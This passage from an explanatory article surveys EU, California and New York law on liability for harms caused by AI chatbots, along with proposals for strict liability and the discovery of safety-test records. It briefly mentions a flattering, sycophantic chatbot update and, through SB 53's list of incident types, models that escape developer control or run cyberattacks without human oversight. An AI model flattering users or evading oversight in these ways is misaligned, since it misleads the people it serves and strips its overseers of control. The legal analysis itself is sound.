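But the duty to assess such misuse applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants, mark exams or decide who gets credit. General-purpose chatbots usually aren't in this category. Most of these rules were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses like those above, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

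A separate part of the Act covers the models behind chatbots. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful models have had to test them, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers, actual or reasonably foreseeable, to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. A fault that affects huge numbers of users might qualify, but one dangerous conversation probably would not.

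The AI Act mainly lets regulators punish companies. Injured people can seek compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive treats software as a product and an AI developer as its manufacturer, so European courts will not repeat the American argument over whether software is a product or a service. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

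A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it. People can claim compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, among other losses. An invasion of privacy isn't enough by itself, so a woman whom a chatbot had undressed in a photograph would have to show medically recognised psychological harm or claim under another law.

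The injured person doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless, but the developer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible then, regardless of what the company's own staff knew. Researchers had published tests for sycophancy 18 months before OpenAI's flattering update, so this defence would probably fail in a similar case today.

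It is less clear how the defence applies to a failure so rare that no practical number of tests would reveal it. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a case about an exploding mineral-water bottle under the previous directive. It refused the defence because manufacturers knew that glass bottles could have hairline cracks, even though no inspection could find every one. A court could reason the same way about chatbots, since developers know that their models sometimes give harmful answers. But the comparison may not persuade a judge, because a crack is a flaw in one bottle, while a model's rare failure is part of the design that every user shares.

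Under the directive, a manufacturer is normally not liable for defects that appear after sale, but it is liable if they result from something still under its control, such as an update, a connected service or the lack of an update needed for safety. This rule fits chatbots well, because their developers can change them at any time. The relevant state of knowledge also includes what people learn while the product remains under the manufacturer's control, so a developer can't rely on what people knew at launch if researchers discover the danger a month later.

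### California's and New York's laws on catastrophic risk

Two American states have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to plan for disasters. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its strictest requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise the results when they release a new model.

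SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the types listed in the law, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that the model conducts without meaningful human oversight, or an escape from the developer's control. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

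New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours.

Most of the harms that caused public disputes in 2025 and 2026 fall outside both laws. A teenager's suicide and the Tumbler Ridge shooting are both far below the threshold. Sexualised images of millions of people would not qualify either, because they are not a listed incident type. ChatGPT's answers about biological weapons are much closer to what the legislators had in mind.

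California addresses some everyday harms separately. SB 243, also in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and lets people injured by a violation sue. AB 316 bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

That second law responds to a difficulty with AI agents. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that a system's independence can shield the people behind it, because nobody specifically chose the act that caused the damage. They suggest that courts examine the system's observable features, including its safety measures, to work out what its developer and user could have foreseen. This would direct attention to choices a company did make, such as giving an agent access to a bank account without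 requiring approval for payments.

### Liability without proof of foresight

Some scholars would go further and make developers pay for certain harms even if nobody could have foreseen them. American courts already apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, where a company has to pay for the damage it causes however careful it was. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed treating the development and release of advanced AI similarly. Andrea Bertolini recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems in a 2025 study for the European Parliament.

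If the $200,000 tests have only a 40% chance of finding the fault, a developer may skip them without being negligent, and the victim's family receives nothing. Under strict liability, the developer would owe the family $20 million. It would still have no financial reason to buy those tests, but it would have a reason to look for cheaper ones, delay the release or offer the chatbot to fewer people. Courts rarely examine such choices in negligence cases, because jurors can't easily say which research a company should have done.

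Weil is most concerned about disasters so large that no company could pay for them. Suppose a model causes $10 million of damage in an incident that had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe was $100 million, but a developer bankrupted by it could not pay for the damage. Weil would let courts add punitive damages in the smaller case to reflect the risk the developer took, and would require developers to carry insurance.

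The main objection is that developers would pay for all the harm their products do but receive only part of the benefit. A developer whose free chatbot helps a million people understand their medical test results earns little from them, and might withdraw the service if it had to pay for every serious mistake. Doctors and drivers generally pay only when they are at fault, so a stricter rule for AI could also discourage people from replacing a dangerous human service with a safer automated one.

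Open models are a harder case. Their developers can't monitor or ban users, so strict liability might end the free release of powerful models, which would hurt researchers and small companies that depend on them. Supporters of strict liability can answer that the developer knowingly gave up control, and that victims shouldn't bear the resulting losses. That argument is persuasive when applied to large companies that release models to gain customers, but much less so when applied to a university laboratory.

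Insurance could spread the cost, and insurers might demand better testing before covering a model. But insurers base premiums on past claims, and there are few for advanced AI. If they have to guess, they could set a premium that ruins a small developer or charge a reckless one far too little.

### When a company's own tests become evidence

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. According to National Law Review, plaintiffs in the ChatGPT cases will probably ask for safety evaluations, red-teaming records and messages about product plans. Lawyers' advice is usually confidential, but a company generally can't hide an ordinary test result by sending a copy to its lawyers.

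*Garcia* shows how a company's research into its own technology can be used against it. The complaint cited Google employees' research into the dangers of LaMDA, an earlier language model that Garcia linked to Character.AI's. Conway held that these allegations, if true, could support a finding that Google actually knew the app was defective. That helped Garcia's aiding-and-abetting claim survive, although such claims usually fail because the plaintiff can't show that the defendant had the required knowledge.

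A developer could conclude that it is safer not to look for harmful uses, as Narayanan and Kapoor feared. Under negligence law this is risky, because a jury can find that a careful company would have run the test. Not looking is more tempting for unusual dangers, where plaintiffs would struggle to prove that anyone should have looked, and a written warning would be the only proof of foresight. There is little direct evidence of how AI developers respond to this risk. National Law Review advises companies that well-documented testing will put them in a "materially better position", which is true mainly if they also act on the results.

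Strict liability would give developers less reason to avoid testing, because they would have to pay damages whether or not they had foreseen the harm. The European directive has a similar effect, since a company can't defend itself by saying it hadn't learned what others knew. If a manufacturer refuses to hand over relevant evidence when ordered to, the court must presume that the product was defective.

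American law already protects one kind of safety work, repairs made after an injury. Under a federal rule of evidence, plaintiffs cannot use such a repair to prove that the company was negligent or its product defective, although they can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a disputed precaution was feasible. The rule is meant to stop companies from leaving a danger in place for fear of seeming to admit fault. It covers improvements OpenAI made after a death much better than tests the company had already run.

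In 2005, Congress made many of hospitals' reports to patient-safety organisations confidential. A similar law might encourage AI developers to share test results that reveal dangers with one another. The 2005 law left patients' original medical records available to the courts. A law for AI developers would have to do the same for their original test records, or families like the Raines could lose their best evidence of what a company knew.
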